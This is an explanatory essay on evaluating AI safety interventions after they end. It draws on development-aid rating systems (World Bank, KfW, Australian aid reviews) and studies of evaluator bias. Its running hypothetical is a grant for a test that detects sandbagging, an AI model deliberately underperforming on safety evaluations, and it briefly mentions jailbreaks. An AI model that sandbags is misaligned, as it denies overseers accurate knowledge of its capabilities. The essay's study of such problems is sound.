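# Judging After the Fact Whether AI Safety Interventions Achieved Their Aims

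## What it means to judge a safety measure after the fact

Ex post evaluation is the assessment of a project, policy or other measure after it has ended or run long enough to show results. Aid agencies and development banks have done this routinely for decades, and many governments do it for public policy. It is still rare in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Funders, AI companies and governments have put money into this effort and made promises about it, mostly based on arguments about what should help.

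An *intervention* is a grant, programme, commitment, safeguard or campaign meant to make AI safer. Its *stated aim* is what the people responsible said it would achieve, either before it started or as it started. Most interventions in the field are of five kinds.

Research grants pay people to work on unsolved problems. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the international fund of that name awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, to promote advanced AI that is "safe, reliable, and beneficial to society". Training programmes try to increase the number of researchers. MATS places fellows with experienced mentors for 12 weeks to "help grow the next generation of researchers" in the field. Company commitments are public promises. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024),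 sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Safeguards are technical defences on a model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes a set that the company switched on with Claude Opus 4 to stop it from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Advocacy and policy work tries to change what governments and companies do. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in late 2020, the large philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy said one of its aims was to raise awareness of how hard it is to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems.

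Some of these aims are far easier to check than others. An evaluator can check whether a company had a framework on its website by the day of the summit, but no one could say when AI had become beneficial to society. The verdict on a safeguard can also depend on which statement of its aim the evaluator chooses. Anthropic wrote that its measures did not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the formula for the nerve agent sarin, so a user who obtains that formula has not shown that the safeguard failed. The full technical report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), gives a wider aim, which includes making models "harder to use for catastrophic harm".

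The word "evaluation" doesn't specify timing. OECD's *Towards a systemic approach to policy evaluation* found that 27 of 41 countries formally define policy evaluation, and such definitions allow for work before a policy (ex ante) as well as after it (ex post). A forecast is made beforehand, so it contains no evidence of results, though it can later serve as a yardstick for them. Monitoring is the continuous collection of data during the work, mainly so that managers can see whether it is on course.

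Pre-release testing is what people in AI most easily mistake for ex post evaluation. Anthropic reported that pre-production tests of a defence suggested a substantial reduction in successful jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Those tests are evidence of how the defence performs under conditions the company arranged. They don't measure how well it works after the public has had the model for six months, and Anthropic itself expected people to find new jailbreaks.

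### One grant, from money to impact

Suppose a funder gives a university group £500,000 over two years to develop a test for sandbagging, in which an AI model deliberately performs worse than it can on safety evaluations. The project would fit under the challenge of preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, the first of two in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The stated aim is that, within a year of the grant's end, three of the five leading developers will run the test before each release and hold back any model that fails.

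The *outputs* are what the grant produces, such as a paper, code or a working test. The *outcomes* are the changes among the people the grant was meant to reach, in this case the developers. The *impact* is the change in the risk from AI, which the grant ultimately aims to reduce.

Evaluators do not use "output" and "outcome" consistently, and INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide from a British organisation that trains charities, warns that confusion persists even in organisations with clear definitions. The standard reference, the OECD and IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), counts new knowledge and skills as outputs. *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, defines an outcome as a change in behaviours, conditions or situations. For AI safety,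 it seems wise to use "output" for things produced and "outcome" only where conduct has changed, because otherwise a funder can count a well-attended workshop as an outcome even if nobody acts differently afterwards. MATS reports 215 or more research publications, which are outputs by that rule, and reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which is an outcome.

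OECD and IsDB note that the team doing the work controls its outputs. The team has less control over what follows, and each further step depends on an assumption that may be false. Even if the university group delivers a test that catches nine in ten of the models the researchers trained to sandbag, developers may never run it, because it takes three weeks and they have a launch date. They may also run it, dislike the result and release the model anyway. If three developers run it and hold back the models that fail, the funder has achieved its outcome and can report that the stated aim was met.

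Even so, the risk from AI may be no lower. The group tuned its test on models it had trained to sandbag, and a model that developed the behaviour on its own might show different signs. The risk could even rise if developers trust a passing result and drop other checks that worked better.

The Seoul commitments have the same gap. Under the heading "Outcome 1", companies commit to identify, assess and manage risks effectively, and to demonstrate this by publishing a framework. But a company can publish a framework and manage its risks no better than before.

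### What would have happened anyway

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. *Attribution* is working out how much of an observed change the intervention caused, which means comparing what happened with the counterfactual.

None of the five developers tested for sandbagging before the grant, and three did a year after it ended. But suppose two of those three already had staff building a similar test and would have finished it by then without the grant. The counterfactual is then two developers, so the grant's effect is one, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would credit it with three. The third developer may also have had other reasons to act, such as questions from a regulator, but attribution in OECD and IsDB's sense does not require the intervention to be the only cause. When nobody can separate the causes, evaluators tend to speak of *contribution*,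 which Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines as an effect that is hard to isolate from other causes at work at the same time.

An intervention can also change when or how well something happens without changing whether it happens. If the third developer would have adopted a test of its own nine months later, the grant brought testing there forward by nine months.

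What would have happened without the grant can differ from what would have happened without the research, though funders have some reason to overlook this. If another foundation would have paid the same group for the same work, the research caused the adoption, but the grant caused almost nothing except freeing the other foundation's £500,000 for something else.

Nobody can observe the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention, so evaluators estimate it. The strongest method is to use a control group of people or organisations that did not receive the intervention. A training programme with hundreds of applicants could in principle create one by choosing participants by lottery. This would not work with only five developers, so an evaluator has to reconstruct what would have happened from interviews, budgets and plans that predate the grant. According to ECG's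 *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, from a group of development banks' evaluation offices, the counterfactual for results close to the outputs is much like the situation before the project. If a grant funded a paper, for example, there was no paper before the grant and there would still be none without it. Outside factors have more influence on higher-level outcomes, so the right comparison is harder to establish.

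Even when a success is well documented, it can be hard to tell how much one intervention contributed to it. Open Philanthropy opened its account of AI governance grants with an example from another field, a study of Soviet nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded in 1991. Ash Carter, the study's lead author, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, Congress created a programme to secure and dismantle the weapons, and by 2013 that programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later spoke of the study's "astounding effect", which is strong testimony. But according to a book Carter co-wrote, quoted in one of Open Philanthropy's footnotes, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he came to brief them. The study may have sped up the law or improved it, which would be a large achievement, but a much smaller one than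 eliminating 7,600 warheads.

The Seoul pledge is similar. Companies promised to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so", in the words of the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A company that had already published one therefore fulfilled the pledge immediately, even though the pledge did not cause it to publish.

### Aim, cause and cost

When people ask whether a safety measure worked, they may be asking whether it met its stated aim, whether it caused the result, or whether it was worth the resources it took. These questions need different evidence and can have different answers. They are easy to blend, and even the World Bank's outcome rating combines how well a project met its objectives with how efficient it was in a single grade.

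The sandbagging grant met its aim, since three developers adopted the test, but it caused only one of those adoptions. The £500,000 grant therefore cost about £167,000 per adoption, or £500,000 if we count only the adoption it caused. Whether either figure is good value depends on how much risk one adoption removes, which the adoption count doesn't measure.

Safety measures also burden people in ways that a budget doesn't show. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier, a program that screens requests to the company's Claude Fable 5 model, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users lose time as a result, and an evaluation that looked only at how much misuse the classifier blocked would miss that loss.

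Anthropic's weapons safeguards illustrate how a safety measure could meet its aim, prevent no harm and still be worth having. The company activated them before it had determined whether Claude Opus 4 was capable enough to need them. If the model could not have given meaningful help to someone making a weapon, the safeguards met their aim but prevented nothing. They may still have been worth having. Anthropic argued that early use let it develop and refine the protections before they became necessary, and that benefit does not depend on how dangerous this model was.

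Judging cost is also complicated because a sensible bet can lose. Open Philanthropy practises "hits-based giving", accepting many grants that achieve nothing for the sake of a few that achieve a great deal, so a single failed grant is poor evidence of bad judgement. A risk of harm, however, can make a grant much less worthwhile. In the funder's own illustration, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of no effect and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the chance of no effect is instead 40%, with a 20% chance of 100 units of damage, the expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. A review that records only "aim met" or "aim not met" doesn't distinguish useless grants from harmful ones, although the harmful ones matter far more to whether the portfolio was worth funding.

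### Why quiet years are weak evidence

Much of AI safety exists to prevent catastrophes, but a year without one is weak evidence that a safety measure works. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year without a certain measure, and the measure, if it works, cuts this to 1%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 0.99 if the measure works and 0.98 if it does not, a ratio of about 1.01 to 1. Someone who was 50% confident that the measure works should be about 50.3% confident after such a year.

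Waiting adds evidence slowly. If the risk is the same every year and the years are independent, the yearly ratios multiply, so ten quiet years favour the measure by (0.99/0.98)¹⁰, or about 1.11 to 1. That raises confidence from 50% to roughly 53%. The change is small because a quiet decade was likely either way, with a probability of 90% if the measure works and 82% if it does not. Even for a measure that removed the risk entirely, the ratio after ten quiet years would be only 1.22 to 1. To get from even odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the measure that halves the risk, an evaluator would need about 227 years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would shift the odds against the measure by a factor of 2, cancelling the evidence from about 68 quiet years.

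Quiet years are stronger evidence when the risk is higher. If the yearly risk is 20% without the measure and 10% with it, ten quiet years are about 3.2 times as likely if the measure works. But they might also mean that the risk was never as high as 20%, which would explain them even better. Assuming a constant risk also makes the inference look easier than it is, because AI systems change from month to month, many interventions run at once, and a quiet period with weaker models is a poor guide to how well a safeguard will work on stronger ones.

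Evaluators therefore have to work with intermediate outcomes, such as how many developers run a test, how often jailbreaks succeed, or where a programme's graduates end up. These happen often enough to be counted, and some happen soon enough to be useful, but evidence linking them to risk is often missing. Open Philanthropy conceded in 2020 that it had no concrete list of intermediate goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome, and that for many candidate goals it did not know whether success would be good or bad. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards.

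For the sandbagging grant, the number of developers who adopt the test is only as meaningful as the evidence that the test catches models that sandbag of their own accord. Researchers could gather some of this evidence by applying the test to models already in use, then studying them more closely to see whether those that fail have hidden abilities more often than those that pass. If both groups have hidden abilities equally often, adoption by three out of five developers would still meet the grant's stated aim, but there would be little reason to think it had made anyone safer.

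## Completion ratings in development aid

A completion rating is a grade for how far a finished project met its objectives. The World Bank, which lends to the governments of developing countries, grades almost every project it finances, and its Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) has collected project data for more than 50 years. There are thousands of these grades, so researchers have been able to compare them with other measures of success, which would be impossible with a handful of grants.

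### How a project gets its grade

The staff responsible for a project are the first to judge it. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, they write a completion report within six months of the project's close. The report describes what the project did and achieved, and the staff rate the project.

IEG, which answers to the Bank's board, then reviews every report it receives. Its manual for reviewers sets out the steps (Independent Evaluation Group, 2024). A reviewer reads the completion report alongside the loan agreement, the Bank's strategy for the country, and the document that made the case for the project. The reviewer takes the objectives from the loan agreement, so staff can't quietly replace one they missed. The reviewer also interviews the project team's last leader, without revealing the proposed ratings. A senior evaluator reads the same documents and comments on the draft,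 an IEG manager or coordinator checks it, and the Bank's regional director has two weeks to respond. New facts or arguments can change a rating, but IEG does not expect to change one if the director only repeats what was in the report. IEG then publishes the review.

IEG does not expect reviewers to look for evidence beyond these documents, and it describes the result as a validation of the Bank's self-evaluation rather than an independent evaluation of the project. A reviewer can notice that a report claims more than its data support, but is unlikely to discover that the data themselves are wrong unless the documents contradict each other.

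Until recently, the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) also sent evaluators into the field for some projects. They visited sites, interviewed people with different stakes in the project, and could change the earlier rating. IEG's *Overall framework* gives the share of projects assessed this way as about 20%, but that figure is out of date. IEG's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* shows that the number of World Bank projects assessed this way fell from 33 in fiscal 2022 to 6 in fiscal 2025, when IEG validated 307 completion reports. (The Bank's fiscal year ends on 30 June.) In fiscal 2026, IEG dropped these assessments and introduced cluster evaluations, which compare field case studies of a small group of related projects. It planned two for the first year.

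The Bank may well learn more from cluster evaluations about why a type of project works, but they don't provide a regular sample of ratings checked on the ground. Without that sample, it is hard to know how often desk reviews give the wrong grade.

### Three judgements, one grade

Bank staff and IEG use the same three criteria. *Relevance* is whether the objectives fitted the Bank's strategy for the country when the project closed. *Efficacy* is how far the project achieved its objectives, and *efficiency* is whether the costs were reasonable for the benefits. They mark each criterion as high, substantial, modest or negligible. For efficacy, "substantial" means the project almost fully achieved its objectives, and "modest" means it partly achieved them. The marks determine the outcome rating, on a scale from 1 to 6.

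| Outcome rating | Value | Marks that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly satisfactory | 6 | High efficacy, high on one other criterion, at least substantial on the third |
| Satisfactory | 5 | At least substantial on all three, but short of the standard for a 6 |
| Moderately satisfactory | 4 | At least substantial on efficacy and one other criterion, modest on the third |
| Moderately unsatisfactory | 3 | Modest efficacy with at least substantial marks elsewhere, or modest on any two criteria and at least substantial on the third |
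| Unsatisfactory | 2 | Modest on all three, or negligible on one |
| Highly unsatisfactory | 1 | Negligible on two or three |

Raters have some room for judgement. For example, a project that would otherwise be satisfactory can get a 4 if it achieved one of its several objectives only modestly.

These rules don't average the marks, so a project with modest efficacy can't be rated above moderately unsatisfactory, however relevant and cheap it was. High efficacy doesn't guarantee a high grade either. A project with modest efficiency gets a 4 whether it fully achieved its objectives or almost did.

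The efficacy rating also depends on what caused the result. The Independent Evaluation Group explains that a project that met its target mainly because of outside factors may deserve only a modest or negligible rating. If conditions got worse, but strong evidence shows that they would have got even worse without the project, the rating can be substantial or even high. Bank projects rarely have a randomised control group, so reviewers mostly rely on cruder methods, such as comparing trends in areas with and without the project, or checking whether the change came before or after the project's activities.

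The sandbagging grant described earlier would probably rate poorly under these rules. It met its target but caused only one of the three adoptions, so IEG could reasonably mark efficacy as modest, which would cap its overall rating at 3.

IEG lowers a project's efficacy rating when the evidence shows too little impact, and also when the completion report provides too little evidence of impact. This discourages staff from making claims they can't support. But a low rating can then result from either a bad project or poor documentation, and ratings can rise over time just because staff keep better records.

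### When the objectives change midway

Some projects change their objectives or targets before they finish. If the Bank judged them only against the original ones, it would penalize teams for sensible changes. If it judged them only against the new ones, teams could lower their targets shortly before the end and report success.

When a revision makes a project less ambitious, the IEG reviewer normally rates the outcome twice, once against the original objectives and once against the revised ones, looking at the project's whole life each time. The reviewer then averages the two ratings, weighting each by the share of the Bank's money paid out while those objectives were in force, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. If the revision makes the project more ambitious, the reviewer generally uses only the new objectives.

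The Independent Evaluation Group gives the example of a skills project in Rwanda that revised its objectives twice. The Bank paid out $2.9 million under the original objectives, $20.5 million after the first revision and $5.8 million after the second. The project scored 3 against the original objectives and 4 against each of the later sets. Its efficacy against the final objectives was high, but modest efficiency kept that score at 4. Weighted by the share of money paid out under each set of objectives, the overall score was (0.099 × 3) + (0.702 × 4) + (0.199 × 4) = 3.9, which rounds to 4, or moderately satisfactory.

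The timing of a revision can greatly affect a project's score. Suppose a project deserves a 2 against its original objectives and a 5 against easier ones. If the team revises the objectives after spending 80% of the money, the score is (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 5) = 2.6, which rounds to 3. If it revises them after spending 20%, the score is 4.4, which rounds to 4. This rewards teams that recognise a problem early. However, if the team has spent only 10%, the score is 4.7, which rounds to 5, the same grade the project would get if the easier objectives had been the original ones. Readers then have to consult the full review to learn how the project did against its original objectives.

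A research funder would have to adapt the method. If it paid a grant in full on the first day, the original aim would carry all the weight, even if the researchers changed direction early and sensibly. Weighting the aims by time might work better.

### The OECD criteria at KfW

The Bank's outcome rating does not cover whether results will last or how the project affects higher-level goals such as poverty or health, both of which many donors assess. IEG reviewers describe the risk that results will not last but do not rate it. Bank guidance tells staff to choose objectives that a project can realistically achieve by the time it closes, and to leave out higher-level objectives beyond its reach.

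The OECD's six evaluation criteria, which donors around the world use, are relevance, coherence (how well an intervention fits with others), effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. KfW, Germany's state-owned development bank, rates projects against them on a six-point scale. Unlike on the World Bank's scale, 1 is the best grade, and grades of 1 to 3 count as success. KfW generally calls a project successful only if effectiveness, impact and sustainability each get a 3 or better, so efficiency can't make up for results that don't last.

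A waterworks may supply a town well when the project closes, even though the local utility can't afford repairs. The World Bank could rate the project satisfactory and describe the risk in a separate part of the review. KfW usually evaluates projects some years after they finish. If the pumps had stopped by then, KfW would have grounds to call the project unsuccessful, even if it had met every objective at handover.

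KfW's rule seems closer to what a safety funder would want to know. A developer that adopts a sandbagging test and abandons it after two releases hasn't become much safer. But evidence about lasting effects takes longer to arrive, and other causes have more time to affect the outcome.

### Why the ratings rose

The average outcome rating for World Bank projects rose from 3.8 for those that closed in fiscal 2013 to 4.3 for those that closed in fiscal 2020, according to the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) report *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024). The share rated moderately satisfactory or better rose from 68% to just over 83%. Both figures then levelled off, at about 4.3 and 84% in fiscal 2023. The latest figures are provisional because IEG had not yet reviewed every project that closed in recent years. IEG planned to extend the series to ratings available by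 30 June 2025, according to its concept note for *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2025* (2025).

The rise had looked even sharper at first. In its 2021 report, the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) found that the share of projects rated moderately satisfactory or better had jumped from 79% to 88% between fiscal 2019 and 2020, the largest increase in five years. IEG ruled out several explanations. The pandemic had not noticeably changed how quickly completion reports arrived, and ratings were already higher before it began. Reviewers had not obviously become more lenient, since they disagreed with the staff's ratings in 15% of cases, compared with 18% the year before. The Bank had not simply moved into easier kinds of project either, because ratings rose in almost every category. Better monitoring could explain part of the increase, but IEG could not account for all of it.

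Much of the jump later disappeared. The 88% came from 194 projects, and IEG was still reviewing or waiting for reports on another 46. By the 2024 report there were 248 projects for fiscal 2020, and the share had fallen to just over 83%. If the first 194 ratings stayed the same, only about two-thirds of the 54 later projects were rated moderately satisfactory or higher. IEG knew that projects with delayed reports tend to get lower ratings, and it had described the increase as unconfirmed. A funder that publishes a success rate before its slowest grantees have reported could easily overstate it in the same way.

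Some of the longer rise may also come from better records. IEG grades the quality of each project's monitoring and evaluation, except for loans that support policy reforms. It reports that the share rated substantial or high rose from 29% in fiscal 2013 to 57% in fiscal 2020 and 64% in fiscal 2023. Since projects lose marks when evidence is missing, some of the later ones probably got higher grades than equally successful projects a decade earlier. IEG's 2021 analysis found that the improvement in monitoring correlated most strongly with efficacy, which is where we would expect this effect to appear. But the correlation could also arise because well-run teams are better at both carrying out projects and documenting them.

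Even after this improvement, more than a third of operations had inadequate monitoring in fiscal 2023. Over fiscal 2020 to 2023, monitoring was inadequate in 64% of transport operations and 57% of governance operations. The outcome ratings for these projects are often based on weak data that a desk reviewer cannot replace.

IEG links the recent plateau in ratings to more work in fragile and conflict-affected countries. Between fiscal 2020 and 2023, the share of closing projects that had spent at least a year in a country the Bank classes as fragile or affected by conflict rose from 31% to 37%, and such projects tend to get lower ratings. Average ratings were almost the same for projects that closed before the pandemic (4.28) and projects that ran partly or wholly during it (4.27). IEG's explanation is that the Bank adapted by changing activities, moving money, extending deadlines and revising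 indicators. That may be right, but the revised indicators may also have been easier to meet, and it is impossible to tell from the averages how much of the stability came from this and how much from resilient projects.

### Whether high ratings mean better results

The main weakness of these ratings, which the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) acknowledges in the overview of its 2024 report, is that they do not directly measure contributions to outcomes such as less poverty or more learning. A project with less ambitious objectives, such as increasing access to a service, may be rated successful without any evidence that it improved those outcomes. This could distort comparisons. In fragile countries, for example, operations that focused on access to services received significantly higher average ratings, although IEG notes that more access doesn't necessarily lead to better learning or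 greater gender equality. IEG adds that sustaining access may be the right goal in some of these countries, so a modest objective isn't always a sign of gaming the ratings.

The Bank's rules partly guard against unambitious objectives by letting the reviewer lower the relevance mark if a project aimed only to produce an output when a more ambitious objective was possible. But a project with modest relevance can still get a 4 if its efficacy and efficiency are substantial, which is enough to count towards the 84%. An AI company that promised only to publish a safety framework could pass in the same way.

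In *How to Assess the Effectiveness of Development Aid Projects*, Laura Metzger and Isabel Günther compared the success ratings of water supply projects, whose results are fairly easy to count, with indicators of how much the water supply had improved. The correlation was weak.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluators were careless, because a rating against objectives should differ from a measure of improvement. Suppose two projects work in towns of the same size, where 40% of households have safe water. One aims to raise that share to 50%, and does so. The other aims for 80% and reaches 65%. The second project brought water to two and a half times as many households, but achieved only 25 of the 40 percentage points it promised. Under the World Bank's rules, it could well get modest efficacy and a 3, while the first gets a 5. Both grades would fairly reflect whether the project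 did what it said it would, but they would badly mislead a donor who used them to decide which approach to repeat.

*Minding the Gap*, a 2023 World Bank paper by Diana Goldemberg, Luke Jordan and Thomas Kenyon, examined whether projects contributed to outcomes across a whole sector of a country. Donor money overall had a discernible but weak association with these outcomes, and the donors' own ratings of project success provided limited information about how much a project had contributed. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model on the text of World Bank project documents and found that the best predictor of a project's contribution was how well its design had been adapted to the country.

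Sector outcomes are a demanding test. A project that improves 50 schools may do exactly what it should without changing national exam results, so it would be unfair to call its high rating wrong. This defence is weaker for large projects, which are more likely to affect national figures. Yet Goldemberg, Jordan and Kenyon found the biggest gaps between ratings and contribution among large projects in countries with weak institutions. Large projects also tend to get the best ratings. In the Independent Evaluation Group's 2021 report, more than 95% of projects above $100 million that closed in fiscal 2020 were rated moderately satisfactory or better, compared with 70% of those below $10 million. The ratings may therefore be least informative about impact for the projects on which the Bank spends the most money.

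### What ratings are still good for

A measure can be a poor guide to impact and still help an institution identify which projects are going wrong. The best-known work of this kind, *Good Countries or Good Projects?*, a 2013 paper by Cevdet Denizer, Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, analysed the ratings of more than 6,000 World Bank projects that the Bank evaluated between 1983 and 2011. Projects did better in countries with better policies and institutions, as many people in development had long believed. But roughly 80% of the variation in ratings was between projects in the same country rather than between countries.

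Most of the difference between success and failure was among projects in the same country, so a donor could not have improved its results mainly by choosing better countries. Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay could explain some of this difference with facts about the projects themselves. Projects that staff had flagged as problematic while the work was still under way received lower ratings, which suggests that the warnings were worth acting on. The quality of the project's manager also made a significant difference.

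The 80% figure probably overstates how much real performance varies within a country. Some of the variation must come from inconsistent reviewers and teams that set themselves easier or harder objectives. These errors would add more to the differences between individual projects than to the differences between country averages. The finding about managers is also ambiguous, because a good manager may run better projects, choose more achievable objectives, or write more convincing reports, any of which would raise the rating.

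The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) similarly uses the ratings to look for warning signs. It found that operations with the longest preparation times, above 1,393 days, had significantly lower outcome ratings, and that projects in fragile countries did better when they reduced their risks more during implementation. IEG does not claim that these relationships are causal. Long preparation might harm a project, or difficult projects might take longer to prepare. Either way, a manager with a project in its fourth year of preparation has reason to look more closely. Other researchers have used World Bank data to test Hirschman's "hiding hand", the idea that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to overcome them.

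These uses require many projects. The 2024 report covers 2,982 operations. If 80% of a sample that size succeed, the margin of error from chance alone is about 1.4 percentage points either way. If 24 of a funder's 30 finished grants succeeded, the margin is about 14 points, so the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. That funder couldn't reliably tell whether it was doing better than last year, or whether one kind of grant did better than another. More grants would reduce this uncertainty but wouldn't correct for objectives that were too easy.

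## How evaluators and reports become biased

Bias pushes verdicts in the same direction, so it doesn't average out over many projects. It can come from the person doing the rating, from someone else who benefits from a good result, from knowing the outcome, or from the choice of which results to report. The best studies of these problems come from foreign aid, psychology and medicine, where researchers had enough cases to measure the biases.

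### Staff who rate their own projects

Staff might rate their own projects generously because a good score helps them get promoted and spares them the work of redesigning a failing project. People who have spent years on a project may also sincerely overrate it. The size of this bias is hard to establish. If an agency sends outside reviewers to only some of its projects, any lower scores they give may mean that those projects were worse rather than that the reviewers were less biased.

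A change in Australia's aid programme came close to an experiment. Every year, the foreign ministry appraises most aid projects with budgets above A$3 million (about US$2 million). Each project's manager drafts the appraisal with a supervisor and scores the project from 1 to 6. Until 2019, colleagues inside the ministry then reviewed the scores. That year, the central evaluation unit began sending the appraisals of finished projects to outside consultants, who could change the scores. Colleagues continued to review the scores of ongoing projects.

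Wood and Howes (2024), in *The impact of independent review on assessments of aid project effectiveness*, used the ongoing projects as a comparison group. They subtracted the change in ongoing projects' scores from the change in finished projects' scores, a method known as difference-in-differences. Ongoing projects had no new reviewers, but anything else that might have made Australian aid better or worse around 2019 should have affected them too. Looking only at finished projects before and after 2019 would have risked confusing those other changes with the effect of the new reviewers.

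After 2018, the average score rose by 0.10 points for ongoing projects and fell by about 0.32 for finished ones. The estimated effect of the new review is therefore −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42 points. Looking only at finished projects would have underestimated the effect by about a quarter.

Wood and Howes's data covered 3,096 appraisals from 2014 to 2022, and their estimate stayed at 0.42 after they adjusted for each project's size, length, sector and region. When they compared each project's final score with its earlier scores, the estimate was 0.45. That is a large change on a scale where the middle half of all scores spans only one point, and it is nearly as large as the seven-year rise in the World Bank's average rating. The two scales differ in detail, but a change of reviewer could create or hide a trend of that size.

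The method works only if the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without the new reviewers. Nobody can observe that, but the two trends did not differ significantly between 2014 and 2018, when both groups had internal review. The ministry had announced the change in advance, so managers could have rushed to close weak projects before the consultants arrived, but Wood and Howes found no surge in early closures.

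The results for 2021 are harder to interpret. The gap in scores between finished and ongoing projects widened that year, and Wood and Howes think the main reason was COVID-19, whose effects the outside reviewers recorded and the internal ones missed. But the ministry also changed its forms. The old form for finished projects covered whether they had achieved their expected outputs and outcomes. The new one covered only outcomes, while the form for ongoing projects still covered both. Outputs are easier to achieve, so the change could have lowered the scores of finished projects alone. Wood and Howes consider that unlikely, partly because both forms changed a lot in 2021 and the scores of ongoing projects didn't fall. That argument isn't fully convincing, because the form for ongoing projects still covered outputs. The new wording can't explain a gap that opened in 2019, but it may mean that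 the effect of independence is somewhat smaller than 0.42.

A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate either. There was no separate measure of success to check the scores against, but the consultants had the full project information and could ask for more, and project teams could contest their verdicts. The results for Papua New Guinea, Australia's largest aid partner, also suggest that the new scores were more accurate. Weak governance and violence make it a very difficult place to run projects. It ranked just below the median country in the appraisals without outside review, but fourth from the bottom in those the consultants had reviewed.

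Scores fell more in Papua New Guinea than elsewhere, even after adjustments for timing and project type. Some researchers had argued that inflated scores do little harm if every project's score is inflated equally, because the ranking stays the same, but here the inflation was unequal. A manager who used the old scores to decide where aid needed fixing would have overlooked one of the places where it most needed fixing.

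It is somewhat surprising that the consultants lowered scores at all, since the ministry was paying them. *The impact of independence on reported aid performance* (Wood and Howes, 2025), the journal version, reaches the same main conclusion about the size of the fall. In the earlier version, Wood and Howes suggest several reasons for the consultants' candour. The consultants belonged to a professional community that values sound evaluation, and they answered to the central evaluation unit, not to the country teams whose work they were marking. In 2020 the ministry also made the scores less prominent in its public reporting, so a low score did less damage. The data aren't enough to tell which of these reasons mattered. Even so, an AI company that wants honest reviews of its safeguards would be wise not to let the team that built a safeguard choose its reviewer.

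### Contractors and governments with a stake

People outside an agency can gain from a good rating too. The World Bank can withhold part of a loan when a project falls short, which hurts companies waiting to be paid from it. Malik and Stone argue in *Corporate Influence in World Bank Lending* that large companies lobby their home governments to get the money released, that those governments pressure the Bank, and that Bank staff then inflate the project's rating to justify the payment.

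To test this, Malik and Stone needed a measure of performance other than the rating. Their research assistants read 4,206 completion reports and scored each project objective from 0 (no progress) to 4 (fully achieved). For example, one education project aimed to raise primary school enrolment in Calcutta from 25% to 30%. Enrolment reached 29%, so the objective scored 3. Malik and Stone averaged these scores for each project and compared the average with the overall rating staff had given. If two projects achieved the same amount but the one with a powerful contractor got a higher rating, they treated the difference as inflation.

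Projects in which a very large multinational had management responsibilities got ratings 0.36 points higher on the six-point scale than their performance predicted. Their borrowers also received about 7 percentage points more of the promised loan. These projects achieved slightly less of what they had set out to do, so better work by the contractors doesn't explain either difference.

But only about 2% of the 1,167 projects in the main analysis, or roughly 25, had such a contractor. Malik and Stone also looked at all large contractors, who worked on 28% of projects. For this group, the link with ratings was weaker and was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for both country and year.

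They also conclude that the influence was limited to American and Japanese companies, whose governments are the Bank's two leading shareholders. The Japanese estimate, 0.91 points, is statistically significant. The American estimate, 0.45 points, just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.06). The French and German estimates were about 0.3 points each, but they are too uncertain to show that American companies had more influence than French or German ones. The estimate for British contractors was −1.7 points, which is very large on a six-point scale and probably reflects how much a few projects can move these figures.

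The research assistants scored performance from reports that staff wrote, so if staff exaggerated the evidence as well as the rating, the method would miss some of the inflation. It could also mistake some deserved ratings for inflated ones, because the overall rating covers relevance and efficiency as well as whether a project met its objectives. And because the study used the staff's own ratings, it doesn't measure how much inflation remained after the Independent Evaluation Group validated them.

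Malik and Stone's most detailed case, the Yacyretá dam in Argentina, fits their claim about money better than their claim about ratings. The American company MWH Global managed the dam's planning, design and construction. The project ran into cost overruns, allegations of corruption and protests over displaced residents, but the Bank still paid out the whole loan. The project was rated "unsatisfactory", however, so nobody had hidden its failure.

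Borrowing governments may also have some influence. Kilby and Michaelowa (2016), in *What influences World Bank project evaluations?*, studied the field assessments that the Independent Evaluation Group used to carry out on some finished projects. Among projects that staff had initially rated the same, a satisfactory rating was 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points more likely if the borrowing country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council at the time of the field assessment. The effect was concentrated in countries that owed the Bank a lot. Kilby and Michaelowa think the United States or other major powers, which want the votes of Council members, probably applied indirect pressure.

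The timing supports their explanation, because a Council seat held when the Bank approved the project, or when staff first rated it, had no such effect. But they tested seven measures of political importance, and only Council membership had a robust effect on ratings. The other six were aid from the United States, aid from the G7, American military aid, how often a country voted with the United States at the UN, how often it voted with the G7 there, and membership of the Bank's board. If none of the seven mattered and the tests were independent, there would be about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of at least one result significant at the 5% level. Kilby and Michaelowa also excluded fiscal 2002, an outlier in which Council members' projects did unusually badly.

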